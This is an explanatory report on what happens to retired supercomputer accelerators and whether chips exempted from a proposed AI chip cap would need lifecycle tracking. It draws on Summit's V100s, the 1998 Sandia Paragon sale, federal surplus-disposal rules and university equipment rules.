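# What happens to retired supercomputer accelerators, and whether chips exempt from a cap need tracking

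## Scientific supercomputers, chip caps and the question of old chips

A scientific supercomputer is a very large computer that a government laboratory, university or weather service uses for research, such as forecasting storms, modeling the inside of a star or predicting how a metal part will age. Many of the largest ones get most of their speed from accelerators, which are chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), that do many calculations in parallel. AI companies train their systems on the same kind of chip. Laboratories retire their supercomputers after roughly five to eight years, and the accelerators are then passed to another owner, returned to the manufacturer or shredded.

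That last step mostly concerns a laboratory's property office. It would concern more people if governments adopted one of the current proposals to limit AI chips and exempted scientific machines. Thousands of accelerators would go uncounted for some years, until the machines were retired and the chips could leave the laboratories.

### One chip, two kinds of work

Summit, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran for the US Department of Energy from 2018 to 2024, is a good example of the overlap. According to WikiChip, an online reference on processors, it had 4,608 nodes, or servers with their own processors and memory. Each node held two ordinary IBM processors and six Nvidia V100 accelerators, for a total of 27,648 V100s. The ordinary processors supplied less than 5 percent of the machine's peak speed.

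Simulation and AI suit the same chips because both break down into huge numbers of small, similar calculations. A simulation divides space into a grid, or matter into atoms, and applies the same formula to every piece at every time step. A neural network multiplies large tables of numbers, and a chip can compute many entries of the result at once because they don't depend on each other.

Scientific simulations generally need more exact numbers than neural network training does. Precision is the number of bits (zeros and ones) that a chip uses for each number. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits. A 16-bit number carries about three, and in the usual format it cannot exceed 65,504. Each step of a simulation starts from the result of the one before, so small rounding errors can add up over a long run, and scientists have generally used 64 bits. Training a neural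 network means repeatedly adjusting millions or billions of numbers in roughly the right direction, and an error in the third digit of one adjustment seldom matters. Chips can also process shorter numbers faster, because they take less circuitry to multiply and less time to fetch from memory.

Nvidia put both kinds of arithmetic into the V100. The fast 16-bit work happens in 640 units called Tensor Cores. In *Highly-scalable, physics-informed GANs for learning solutions of stochastic PDEs* (2019), a project that ran on Summit, the description of the hardware gives each Tensor Core 64 combined multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle. Counting each of those as two operations gives 81,920 per cycle for the chip, and at about 1.5 billion cycles a second that comes to 125 trillion operations a second, or 125 teraflops. WikiChip's figures for the three common precisions, multiplied up to the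 whole machine, look like this (a petaflop is 1,000 teraflops):

| Precision | One V100 | One node (six V100s) | All 27,648 V100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 7.8 teraflops | 46.8 teraflops | 216 petaflops |
| 32-bit | 15.7 teraflops | 94.2 teraflops | 434 petaflops |
| 16-bit | 125 teraflops | 750 teraflops | 3,456 petaflops |

These are theoretical peaks, and sources differ slightly. *Pushing the limit of molecular dynamics with ab initio accuracy* (2020) gives 720 teraflops for a node at 16 bits. The most important comparison is between the top and bottom rows, where a V100 is sixteen times as fast at 16 bits as at 64. The Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, uses 64-bit speed, so a machine's rank badly understates what its chips could do for AI.

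US export controls measure AI chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits per operation. A V100 performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 125 times 16, or 2,000. The H100, one of Nvidia's most common AI chips in the mid-2020s, performs 989 trillion, for a TPP of 15,824. By this measure, one V100 is about 0.13 H100-equivalents, and the whole of Summit is about 3,500.

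Summit's users made full use of its 16-bit performance. *The Future of Computing* (2019) describes Summit as built for both simulation and AI, and cites a video-recognition model that took 50 hours to train on one node and 14 minutes on 256. In *Scaling Up Data Parallelism in Decentralized Deep Learning* (2025), researchers trained image and language models on Summit and called it ideally suited to such work because of its Tensor Cores, fast links and storage inside each node. Summit also ran conventional simulations, including the materials calculations in *Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems for faster-than-real-time precipitate aging predictions* (2026), which also used Frontier, its successor at Oak Ridge. Some projects combined simulation and AI, such as the 2020 molecular-dynamics work, which used machine learning to simulate 100 million atoms. According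 to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, Summit also served a US pilot programme in its last year that gives researchers computing time for AI. A chip with a scientific owner may therefore do AI work even before it is sold.

### A production cap and a scientific exemption

A production cap is a proposed limit on how many AI accelerators companies may make or owners may hold. Supporters point out that frontier AI training needs thousands of specialised chips, which very few firms can make. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, an early 2026 essay by Itay Knaan Harpaz, argues that governments should act at chip factories because these, unlike data centres, are hard to conceal. It proposes a full halt to the production and sale of new accelerators for AI training clusters.

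He also expects a halt to disrupt scientific computing, weather modelling and medical imaging, which use the same chips. His essay has no exemption for them; he relies on existing hardware to carry current work. Someone trying to pass such a cap into law might well include one, because weather services and national laboratories have a sympathetic case and use a small share of the chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, estimates that share from Nvidia's accounts. Sales of data-centre chips jumped with the AI boom while nothing comparable happened in the other fields that use them, so AI must account for the vast majority. On that reasoning, a scientific exemption, under which chips for scientific supercomputers do not count against the cap, would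 remove a serious objection while weakening the cap only slightly.

A treaty can let scientific computing continue without exempting the chips from monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its list of chip clusters that inspectors must monitor includes "every supercomputer", so a laboratory could keep running its simulations under observation. The draft allows special permissions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but these apply to particular training runs and leave the chips on the register.

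As of late 2026, no government appears to have a production cap on AI accelerators in force, or a scientific exemption from one. The leaders of the United States and China, on whose agreement Scher and colleagues' plan depends, met in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the AI result the US Treasury Secretary reported was that humans should take part in military decisions. He spoke of chip limits only as limits on what China may buy.

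The closest thing to a precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule, an American export rule that the Biden administration published in January 2025. It set ceilings on chip sales to most countries, which Defense One (2025) put at 50,000 GPUs per country for buyers without trusted status. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explained that orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs needed no licence and did not count against the national ceilings, and that many of those orders came from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. The exemption depended on the size of the order, not its purpose. Measured in H100s, an order the size of Summit would have been about twice the limit. The US Commerce Department formally rescinded the rule on 16 November 2026 and noted that it "has never been enforced", according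 to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

A later American draft came closer to addressing old chips because its conditions would have continued to apply after the sale. Reuters reported in The Business Times' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* that installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could avoid licensing if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer accepted software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster. According to a commentary from Fudan University, officials withdrew the draft before issuing it.

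### How a chip outlasts its exemption

Under a scientific exemption, a chip's status would depend on its first owner and first use, both of which can end while the chip still works. Oak Ridge had planned to shut Summit down at the start of 2024, but kept it running for most of another year because staff thought researchers could still get value from it. When the laboratory announced the November retirement, Summit was the ninth most powerful computer on the Top500 list. The notes to If Anyone Builds It's *AI Chip Production Monitoring* assume that AI chips last only a few years, and conclude that sales of chips matter less than sales of the equipment for making them. Summit fits that assumption poorly, because its accelerators served for about six years, until their owner decided to retire them.

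What happens next depends on disposal rights, the contractual right to decide the fate of a machine when it retires. The laboratory may hold them, or the manufacturer, or a funding agency. Whoever does has seven main choices:

- The laboratory keeps the machine, or part of it, for lesser work such as teaching and software tests.
- The owner moves it to another of its sites.
- The owner donates it to a university or a smaller institution.
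- The owner auctions it, whole or in lots.
- The maker takes it back, and may resell it whole or in parts, a trade known as remarketing.
- A recycler takes it apart for metals and reusable components.
- A contractor shreds it.

Shredding is the only option certain to take every chip out of use. Recycling does the same if the recycler goes straight to recovering the metal, but a recycler who finds working accelerators has a reason to sell them instead, through auctions, brokers, refurbishers or online listings. All the other options leave chips that someone can use again.

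Leakage occurs when an exempt chip ends up in a use that the cap was meant to limit. One remedy is lifecycle tracking, which records each chip's owner, location and condition from manufacture to verified destruction. Tracking takes money and effort, and whether a regime would need it depends on how many chips have left laboratories in working order, how much computing power the next retirements will release, and how the cap counts chips.

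### Three ways to count, and what each does to a resold chip

"Cap" covers several different rules, some of which do not concern chips. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning the development of AI systems above a set amount of computation, so a chip's age, owner and history would make no difference. Three other kinds of limit concern hardware, and a resold scientific chip would be treated differently under each.

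A cap on chip production counts each accelerator once, at the factory. It does not count exempt chips, even if they are sold seven years later, because a sale produces no new chip. Regulators would therefore not catch the sale. Knaan Harpaz's moratorium works the same way because it applies only to new accelerators.

In a hypothetical example, a cap allows 100,000 accelerators a year for AI and exempts 5,000 more for science. From the seventh year on, if every retired scientific chip went to AI companies, they would receive 105,000 a year, 5 percent over the limit. The excess in computing power would be much smaller while chip designs keep improving, because older chips are slower. A V100, for example, has about an eighth of the speed of an H100 at 16 bits. A tighter cap would raise the price that laboratories could get for old accelerators by making accelerators scarcer. If the cap were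 strict enough to freeze chip design, old accelerators would also be nearly as good as new ones, which would raise the price further.

A cap on chips held applies to the number each owner, or each country, possesses on a given date. It can cover a resold chip, because the buyer's total rises when the chip arrives, but this depends on what the law exempts. If the law exempts the laboratory, the exemption ends on the day of sale and the chip counts toward the buyer's total. If the law exempts the chip itself, for instance by serial number, the exemption passes to the buyer and the chip stays outside the cap.

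The regulator also has to learn of the sale, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a registry that owners must update whenever chips change hands. Old hardware is the hardest to include in such a count. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute*, an essay in favour of removing all AI chips, suggests paying people to hand in unaccounted-for ones and concedes that accounting for chips gets harder the further back in time it goes.

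A limit on cluster size restricts how many chips may work together without supervision, but not the total number of chips. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, measured by speed (15,824 teraflops at 16 bits) or accelerator memory (1,280 gigabytes), for chips that share a site or a fast network. They estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years to complete the largest training run their draft permits. The memory test is meant to make it harder to spread one training run over many small groups of chips.

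Old accelerators cross the memory threshold before the speed threshold. Each V100 in Summit had 16 gigabytes of memory, so 81 of them cross the memory threshold, while it takes 127 to cross the speed threshold. One Summit rack held 18 nodes with 108 V100s, which together had 1,728 gigabytes of memory and a speed of 13,500 teraflops. Anyone who bought that rack and switched it on would have a cluster subject to monitoring, even if the chips had previously been exempt.

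Eighty V100s would fall just within the cluster threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft, so all of Summit's accelerators could be split among 346 sites without any site exceeding it. The draft forbids owners to break up a cluster to get under the threshold, and it asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales above 1 H100-equivalent. Seven V100s come to 0.88 H100-equivalents, so small sales of chips this old could fall below that threshold too. A separate clause counts a decommissioned AI chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction.

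## 1998 to 2000: Sandia sells a supercomputer, buys it back, and the rules on surplus machines

In 1998 Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which designs most of the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons, sold a retired Intel supercomputer called the Paragon to a small California company for $30,888. It is one of the best-documented sales of a retired American supercomputer. In July 1999 Sandia bought the machine back for $88,888.88, after press reports raised fears that it would end up in China. Officials found it in a California warehouse. The case is relevant to leakage because the sale broke several property rules but, according to Sandia's lawyers, probably no export rule.

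The fullest account is *Inspection of the Sale of a Paragon Supercomputer by Sandia National Laboratories* (1999), by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog at the Department of Energy (DOE).

### Ten million dollars of computer for $30,888

Sandia bought the Paragon from Intel on 1 July 1993 for $9.554 million, as a research machine for the nuclear weapons programme. *Statement of Dr. Gilbert Weigand*, testimony to Congress by the Energy Department's head of weapons computing, describes 1,872 nodes with a combined peak of 140 billion calculations a second. Few computers could match that in 1993, although one V100 from Summit is about 55 times as fast in 64-bit arithmetic. Universities and military laboratories used the Paragon over the internet to learn how to program machines with so many processors. Sandia sometimes disconnected it from the network, swapped the disks and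 ran classified calculations of weapon accidents and shock waves.

By the autumn of 1997 the laboratory had a new machine fifteen times as powerful as the Paragon. Keeping the Paragon running would have cost nearly $3 million, and it broke down too often for weapons work. Sandia's director gave Congress a lower figure, about $1 million a year, and said the Paragon ran 10 to 50 hours between interruptions. He also testified that Sandia offered only two-thirds of it for sale and kept the rest, including every disk that had carried classified work (Robinson, *Statement of C. Paul Robinson*).

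Sandia first tried to sell the machine in June 1998 and received one bid, for $2,550. It rejected the bid and declared the machine "excess", the official term for property no longer needed. EHI Group USA then contacted the laboratory, saying that it owned a Paragon and needed parts. Sandia advertised the machine again on 16 September, received EHI's bid of $30,888 on 25 September and accepted it four days later. EHI got 21 cabinets of processors and disks for about a third of one percent of the machine's original price.

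### The steps that Sandia skipped

Energy Department rules treat some surplus, including anything under export control, as high-risk property. Staff must evaluate it for national security and nuclear proliferation risks before it leaves a site. In 1998 the export limit for computers was 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), a speed rating US officials used before TPP. Sandia's chief information officer rated the Paragon, if reassembled, at 190,000 MTOPS. Weigand gave a range of 150,000 to 200,000 depending on the configuration, so even the lowest estimate was 75 times the limit.

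Sandia's property administrator knew that the Paragon was over the export-control limit but wrongly concluded that it was not high-risk. Early in 1998 he had asked a colleague about a different supercomputer, and the colleague told him that it was not high-risk, although its speed put it under export control. He assumed the same was true of the Paragon. The colleague's answer contradicted the department's regulations, which define export-controlled property as high-risk, as the administrator conceded when inspectors interviewed him.

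Nobody considered whether the Paragon also belonged in a second high-risk category, which covers equipment used to design or test weapons, though it arguably did. Sandia had trained its storekeepers to recognise weapon parts, and they were good at it, but the laboratory had put very little emphasis on computers.

Officials disagreed about how serious this was. A DOE review team concluded in September 1999 that Sandia had followed the high-risk procedures. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that it had not, and the department's procurement director later objected that the Paragon was not a weapon component. That is true, but the Inspector General's finding was based on the categories for export control and weapons research, which the director did not address, so the Inspector General's argument is stronger.

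Because nobody did the review, no senior manager heard about the sale. The vice president who had run Sandia's national security programmes called it "enormous stupidity" and said he would have refused it.

Sandia also cut short the time other federal sites and agencies had to claim the machine. The rules required Sandia to list it for 15 days to the Energy Department's own sites, then for 21 days to other federal agencies. Sandia first listed the Paragon on 10 September, so the sale could not lawfully take place before 16 October, but it accepted EHI's bid on 29 September. The administrator pointed out that the period had ended by the time EHI collected the machine in late October, but admitted that a request from another agency in the meantime would have caused a problem. No agency made such a request. According to Robinson, Oak Ridge ran a similar Paragon and declined this one even for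 spare parts.

Sandia sold EHI about 130 disks from the unclassified side of the machine with their contents intact, although the rules required it to wipe them. Staff chose not to because they wanted a better price, and a Paragon without its operating system would have been worth only its scrap value. Sandia had demagnetised the 42 classified disks, and a technician described triple-redundant procedures for keeping classified data off the unclassified ones, but no one checked what was on the disks it sold. After the buy-back, department specialists tried to read some of them and could recover nothing intelligible.

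According to Robinson, the sale also included 34 manuals, guides and notes, which were under a tangle of computer cables. The buyer himself said several of them should not have been in the sale. Manuals matter in export law because the US treats giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. When the inspectors finished, the Commerce Department was still investigating whether a deemed export had occurred.

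Sandia also left the required export clause out of its invitation to bid. Its shipping papers carried a general warning about export controls, but EHI saw the warning only when it collected the machine.

### Intel's warning

EHI's chief executive had asked Intel for Paragon parts in July 1998, before he bought Sandia's machine. When Intel requested the serial number of the computer he wanted to repair, he gave incorrect numbers. He then agreed that the parts were for two Paragons that Intel knew were in China, exported with Commerce Department approval for oil exploration. The parts would not have fitted either machine. Intel stopped dealing with him in August.

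On 7 December, six weeks after title to Sandia's machine had passed, Intel's supercomputer manager described all this in an e-mail to a member of Sandia's technical staff. He wrote that Intel had no confirmation, but "the feeling was the parts were headed to China". The recipient forwarded the message to the property administrator the same day, but it went no further, and no one told Sandia's export control and counterintelligence offices. The chief information officer later defended this by saying that Intel had offered only "unsupported speculation". Intel's manager denied ever saying that Sandia's own Paragon was going to China.

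The same employee raised the matter again in June 1999, after a two-day security stand-down. This time it reached an export official, who checked the chief executive against the government's lists of banned buyers. The official considered telling counterintelligence but went on holiday without doing so. On 13 July an Albuquerque television reporter called with a garbled tip that Sandia had sold a Cray supercomputer to China. The next day the property administrator phoned EHI and learned that its chief executive was a Chinese citizen in the United States on a work visa.

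Federal and laboratory officials inspected the warehouse on 16 July, and Sandia had its computer back on 21 July. EHI had first asked for $1.4 million, about 45 times what it paid. The chief information officer's offer allowed for a Chinese joint venture behind the company that would want a return of at least 18 percent. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Buys Back Computer Sold to Chinese Man* reported that a congressman demanded the Energy Secretary's resignation, and that the Secretary had suspended all sales of surplus containing export-controlled technology.

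### Sandia's defence and the law firm's opinion

Robinson told Congress that Sandia had sold the machine to an American company, that it never left the country, and that the buyer never got it working. When officials opened the warehouse, everything appeared to be there, still sealed in its original plastic. But the buyer's chief executive had complained in November 1998 that the system did not run, which he could hardly have known without unpacking some of it. There is no sign in either account that the Paragon ever worked for him.

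Robinson also argued that the rules had pushed the laboratory toward the sale. Property regulations required contractors to get as much money as they could for surplus but were vague about when they could withhold sensitive items. Civil rights law made it risky to refuse a buyer because of citizenship. Sandia's lawyers doubted that the laboratory could have refused EHI on that ground even if it had asked about it. The DOE Office of Inspector General recommended that the department's General Counsel decide whether laboratories may ask about foreign ownership.

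Sandia had also asked an outside law firm whether the sale broke export law. The firm replied on 23 July 1999 that a sale inside the United States falls under the export regulations only if the seller knows that the buyer will illegally export the item, or if the seller releases controlled technology or software source code to a foreign citizen. Sandia said it had known of no planned export, so the first condition was not met. Whether the second was met remained unclear because of the 34 manuals. The opinion may also not be impartial, since Sandia commissioned it after the story broke.

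Under a production cap with a scientific exemption, exempt chips could leak without leaving the country. For example, a laboratory in Tennessee could sell its exempt accelerators to an AI company in Virginia. On the firm's reading, export rules would not apply to that sale unless the seller knew that an illegal export would follow. The exemption would therefore need a separate rule on resale.

A test based on knowledge also gives sellers little reason to ask questions. US export rules count deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but a property office that sells by sealed bid can remain unaware of the facts without trying to avoid them. Sandia checked EHI against two lists of banned parties, found no match, and had nothing else to check. Intel had the most telling information about the buyer but had no part in the sale.

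By the time Intel shared what it knew, Sandia had no right to take the Paragon back and had to buy it, paying nearly three times the sale price after nine months. Luckily, the buyer, EHI, had kept everything in one warehouse, so a phone call was enough to locate the machine. The shipping papers required EHI to pass the export warning on to any later buyer, but not to tell Sandia who that buyer was. If EHI had broken the 21 cabinets into parts and sold them, Sandia could have traced them no further than EHI's own records.

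Robinson suggested closing the gap by requiring laboratories to destroy export-controlled surplus instead of selling it. He also proposed a rule letting the laboratories refuse buyers under foreign influence.

### Savannah River tries shredding everything

The Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which made material for nuclear weapons, had been selling old office and control-room computers to a scrap dealer at about 10 cents a pound. In 1999 one of the dealer's employees found a floppy disk labelled "Secret". The disk held nothing classified, but the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of Surplus Computer Equipment Management at the Savannah River Site* (2000) reports that staff then examined 23 hard drives from the same sales and found that very few had been cleared. Five held restricted nuclear information, and two of those came from the system that ran the site's alarms and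 access badges.

Westinghouse, the site's contractor, stopped the dealer from shipping two trailer loads of the equipment to China and bought the goods back. An earlier shipment had already left around July 1999. The dealer had warned Westinghouse about it and waited about two weeks for an answer. An export control officer tried to identify the broker, but the goods left before she got a name. The dealer believed the shipment contained no hard drives, but he had kept no inventory, so nobody could establish what China had received.

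Westinghouse then decided to destroy all surplus computer equipment in a machine built for junk cars, reasoning that sorting the risky items from the harmless ones would take too many hours. More than 2,100 boxed personal computers, all in working order, were waiting to be destroyed. The inspectors replied that no regulation required destroying everything, and Savannah River dropped the policy. The episode was about data, and a chip cap would be about the hardware itself, but a seller who cannot easily tell which items matter would face the same temptation to shred all of them.

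### The order of disposal today

The rules that Sandia broke still govern the department's supercomputers, in a revised form. The Department of Energy (2016) rewrote them to remove dead references and said that it was adding no new requirements. They were still in force in June 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Contracts and Property Management*, and they bind the companies and universities that run the national laboratories on the department's behalf. A retired machine goes through these steps until someone takes it:

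1. The laboratory assesses whether the machine is high-risk property. It may not transfer or dispose of anything without this assessment.
2. Computer staff erase all data and software and attach a tag to certify that they have done so.
3. The laboratory offers the machine to the department's other sites through an internal electronic listing. Items that suit the Laboratory Equipment Donation Program get another 30 days, during which colleges and universities can ask for them.
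4. If nobody has claimed it, the laboratory reports it to the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles surplus property for the whole federal government. GSA lists it for other agencies.
5. Property that no agency wants becomes surplus, and GSA offers it as a donation, largely through state offices that pass it on to public bodies and some charities.
6. Whatever remains goes on public sale.
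7. The laboratory may abandon or destroy the machine if an official finds in writing that it has no commercial value, or that storing it would cost more than a sale would bring in.

For years the listing in the fourth step appeared on a website called GSAXcess. GSA has since moved it, along with its auction site and its programme for giving computers to schools, to a single system described in GSA's *Personal Property Management System (PPMS)*. In 2013, agencies generally had 21 days to claim an item, according to GSA's *For Federal Agencies*.

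The third and fourth steps may not overlap, and the department can use a quicker method in unusual cases, such as a shortage of storage space. An agency that is replacing equipment can also skip most of the steps by selling the old item or trading it in before declaring it excess, and putting the money toward the new one. Sandia first tried to sell the Paragon this way, under what is known as exchange/sale authority.

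GSA can sell a surplus machine publicly through an online auction, as it did with the climate supercomputer Cheyenne in 2024, or the company running the laboratory can hold its own public sale under an exemption that GSA granted in a 1965 letter. The highest bid normally wins. A laboratory can negotiate with one buyer if it has received no acceptable bids, or if the equipment is so specialised that few people would bid, as is the case with many supercomputers.

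At the last step, a laboratory may destroy property only if it is worthless or would cost more to keep than it would sell for. A cap that drove up the price of old chips would make this condition harder to meet. A laboratory that wanted to shred working accelerators would need another ground, such as the documented exemptions that an Under Secretary of Energy can approve for a particular programme or site.

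### Where the security review enters

The review comes before the first listing and applies to gifts to universities as well as sales. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 109-1.5303 Procedures*, staff must decide whether an item is high-risk and what controls it needs, document the decision, and send the papers with the item to its next owner. They should do this early in the item's life, except for parts that are hard to reach inside a complex operating system. A laboratory might therefore not review a supercomputer's accelerators until it takes the machine apart.

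The definition of high-risk property includes computers in general, but the security procedures cover only four kinds: items specially made for the nuclear fuel cycle, parts of nuclear weapons and things that resemble them, equipment connected with weapons research, and property that needs an export licence. Other computers need little more than wiping. An accelerator from a civilian laboratory would normally get a full security review only through the export category, so whether it gets one depends on the chip-export threshold when the laboratory retires it. If the threshold changes, the same chip could go from high-risk to ordinary surplus or the reverse.

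High-risk status does not by itself prevent a sale. Robinson's proposal to destroy all export-controlled surplus did not become the general rule. Laboratories must scrap or destroy only nuclear weapon components and the most sensitive nuclear equipment, unless they get approval for an alternative. They may sell an export-controlled computer with a notice that warns the buyer about export laws and about making false statements on where the property is going.

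Equipment from weapons research is more tightly controlled, and the laboratory is not allowed to put it on the ordinary lists. A programme official has to tag it because, according to the regulation, disposal staff lack the technical knowledge to recognise it, as happened with the Paragon. The programme must then remove the equipment's sensitive features while preserving its commercial value as far as practicable. That makes sense for a machine tool with a special fitting, but it is much less clear what anyone would remove from an accelerator whose only sensitive feature is the work it used to do.

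### Good records, up to the gate

While a laboratory owns a machine, it has to keep records that would be useful to a regulator enforcing a cap. The Department of Energy requires it to record the serial number, location, custodian, condition of use and high-risk status of each accountable item, and to add a reference to the disposal document when it disposes of the item. Staff must count high-risk property every year and account for all of it.

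These records have two weaknesses for lifecycle tracking. First, they cover equipment, which the regulations define as something complete in itself that does not ordinarily become part of something else. An accelerator inside a server is a part, so a laboratory could comply fully by keeping a record for each cabinet or node and none for the chips, although nothing prevents it from recording more.

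The second is that tracking stops when the machine leaves. Where practicable, staff remove the government's markings before property goes outside the department. The standard sale clause makes the purchaser responsible for any export clearance. A purchaser that resells must pass on the department's export guidance but does not have to report the resale. EHI would be in much the same position today.

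### Oak Ridge gives away its tape libraries

The sequence can work smoothly when the property is ordinary. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had six units of an old data-storage system, in which eight robots on rails fetched tape cartridges from a library of more than 20,000. The system still worked after ten years, but its manufacturer had stopped developing the tapes, and the laboratory had bought a smaller and faster replacement.

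Paul Abston, who ran the group responsible, thought the laboratory could dismantle the units for recycling, dismantle and store them until someone wanted them, or find a new owner who would come and dismantle them. He preferred the last option because it was the cheapest and kept unrecyclable parts out of a landfill. He advertised the units on GSAXcess, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the federal weather agency, took four. Two went to its computing centre in West Virginia and two to its climate laboratory in Princeton.

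No other agency wanted the last two units, so Abston found two commercial firms to take them. One of the firms leases computer hardware to large companies and sells refurbished equipment. The firms packed and shipped the units at their own expense.

The property was tape storage, which a chip cap would not cover, and the outcome made sense for everyone involved. But after one round of offers to federal agencies, a third of the units went straight from a national laboratory to the secondary market. The laboratory wanted to save money and avoid waste, and a reseller who pays for the removal meets both goals. Accelerators would appeal to the same kind of firm, and Abston's reasoning would apply equally to them unless a rule required him to consider something else.

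### University machines and state surplus

Many scientific accelerators belong to universities, which often buy them with federal grants. The Energy Department's property rules mostly leave these machines to the government-wide grant rules in 2 CFR part 200. How a machine is handled depends first on who holds title. If the government kept title, the machine remains federal property even at a university. The funding agency then has to report it for the same screening as its own surplus, as GSA's *Reporting Excess Property* explained in 2013.

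More often the university holds title from the time it buys the equipment, subject to conditions in section 200.313 of the grant rules. It must use the machine for the funded project as long as the project needs it, record the machine's serial number, location and condition, and check the inventory at least every two years. The records must also show the date of disposal and any sale price.

When the work is over, the university can keep, sell or throw away any unit with a market value of $10,000 or less and owes the funding agency nothing further. The limit was $5,000 until a revision in 2024. For a unit worth more than $10,000, the university may have to ask the agency for instructions, but it can go ahead without them if the agency doesn't answer within 120 days. The agency can also claim its share of the value. If a grant paid for 60 percent of a server and the university sells it for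 $20,000, the agency is entitled to $12,000, less a small allowance for the cost of selling. Another statute lets agencies waive all these conditions for university research equipment.

The government's interest here is mainly financial. A university that pays the agency's share has met its obligation, whether the buyer is a high school or an AI company. Old accelerators could also fall below the $10,000 limit if the university values each server separately, even when the whole cluster is worth far more. The Energy Department tells its programme offices to make sure grant recipients have a system for high-risk property, using the department's own rules as guidance, but that instruction doesn't cover grants from other agencies.

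Section 200.313 requires states to manage and dispose of grant-funded equipment under their own laws. State law or university policy also governs machines that a public university bought with state money. Procedures vary by state, but a common one is to offer surplus to other public bodies first and then sell it by auction or sealed bid, much as the federal government does. Buyers who ship a machine abroad must still obey federal export law, but a public university can generally sell its old accelerators to another American owner without a federal security review.

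## 2009 to 2020: Clusters given to other institutions, and Titan taken apart

Most of the supercomputers that American agencies retired in the early 2010s went into an industrial shredder, according to Route Fifty (2015), a news site for state and local government. A few owners gave or lent theirs to universities, where some ran for many more years. Almost all the chips in these donated and lent machines were ordinary processors, which a cap on AI accelerators would not cover, but the machines are good evidence of how long retired hardware can stay in use and how much its first owner knows about it later. Titan, Summit's predecessor at Oak Ridge, got most of its speed from 18,688 GPUs, and a recycler shredded most of them.

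### Los Alamos gives clusters to computer scientists

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, also runs clusters (groups of servers joined by a fast network) for unclassified research. The PRObE project (Parallel Reconfigurable Observational Environment) reused some of those clusters. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of academic research in the United States, contributed $10 million, according to Los Alamos's *National Science Foundation funds Computer Systems Research Center*. The New Mexico Consortium, a nonprofit that links the laboratory with the state's three research universities, ran the project's centre. It opened in October 2012 with 2,048 retired Los Alamos computers, according to Carnegie Mellon University, one of the partners.

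Its users were researchers who write the software that runs large groups of computers. Most had only a few dozen nodes at their own universities. Rented cloud machines gave them little control over the network or over hardware failures, which they needed to cause on purpose to test their software. *PRObE* (Gibson, Grider and colleagues, 2013) describes a main cluster of 1,024 nodes, each with two processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. One team used 384 of those nodes to test a storage system whose predecessor had been tried on only 16.

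The computers were free, but running them was expensive. In *Repurposing Supercomputers*, the project's manager, Andree Jacobson, put the cost of one megawatt of electricity at about $1 million a year, which the NSF paid. He kept labour cheap by hiring close to 40 high-school students over six years. He told Route Fifty that two people needed about two months to check and repair a cluster of more than 1,000 machines.

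Manufacturers often no longer stocked the parts, so each cluster came with spares, typically about 20 percent. When those ran out, technicians could take parts from other machines, so a register that listed only whole servers would soon have been out of date.

The founders' article also includes a photograph of about a quarter of a Los Alamos supercomputer, captioned "recently decommissioned and, probably, destroyed". Gary Grider, who co-wrote the article, was acting head of the Los Alamos division that ran its supercomputers. The caption may just be loosely worded, but it suggests that even people close to a machine did not always know what happened to it.

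PRObE also passed a retired Los Alamos machine to the University of New Mexico in 2017 (insideHPC, 2017). According to the UNM Center for Advanced Research Computing's *LANL donation adds to UNM supercomputing power*, the machine had more than 500 nodes and a speed of 45 to 50 teraflops, nine times the combined power of the four machines it replaced. It was about as fast as a single node of Summit, which opened the next year.

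Carnegie Mellon got retired servers in 2014, this time from a system with accelerators. Los Alamos had retired Roadrunner, the first computer to perform a million billion calculations a second, and a smaller unclassified sibling called Cerrillos. Both paired ordinary AMD processors with IBM's Cell accelerators. The university borrowed 448 Cerrillos servers for at least two years under an existing research contract. It did not ask for the Cells, because its researchers wanted to study large numbers of computers and preferred more servers to more accelerators (Carnegie Mellon University's *New Computing Cluster at Carnegie Mellon Traces Lineage to Los Alamos' Roadrunner* (2014)). The Energy Department kept title to the servers, so on paper it could still ask for them back, which it could not have done after a donation.

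### Ranger's racks go to Africa

The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) at the University of Texas at Austin retired Ranger, an NSF-funded supercomputer with no accelerators, in 2013 after five years of service. TACC could divide it because the designers had used standard parts and any rack could run by itself (Trader, 2014, *NSF Petaflopper Skips Retirement for New Life in Africa*). Forty racks went abroad, and TACC's *International Partners* lists 20 for South Africa, 16 for Tanzania and 4 for Botswana. Others stayed in Texas, at Texas A&M, the Baylor College of Medicine and a University of Texas laboratory.

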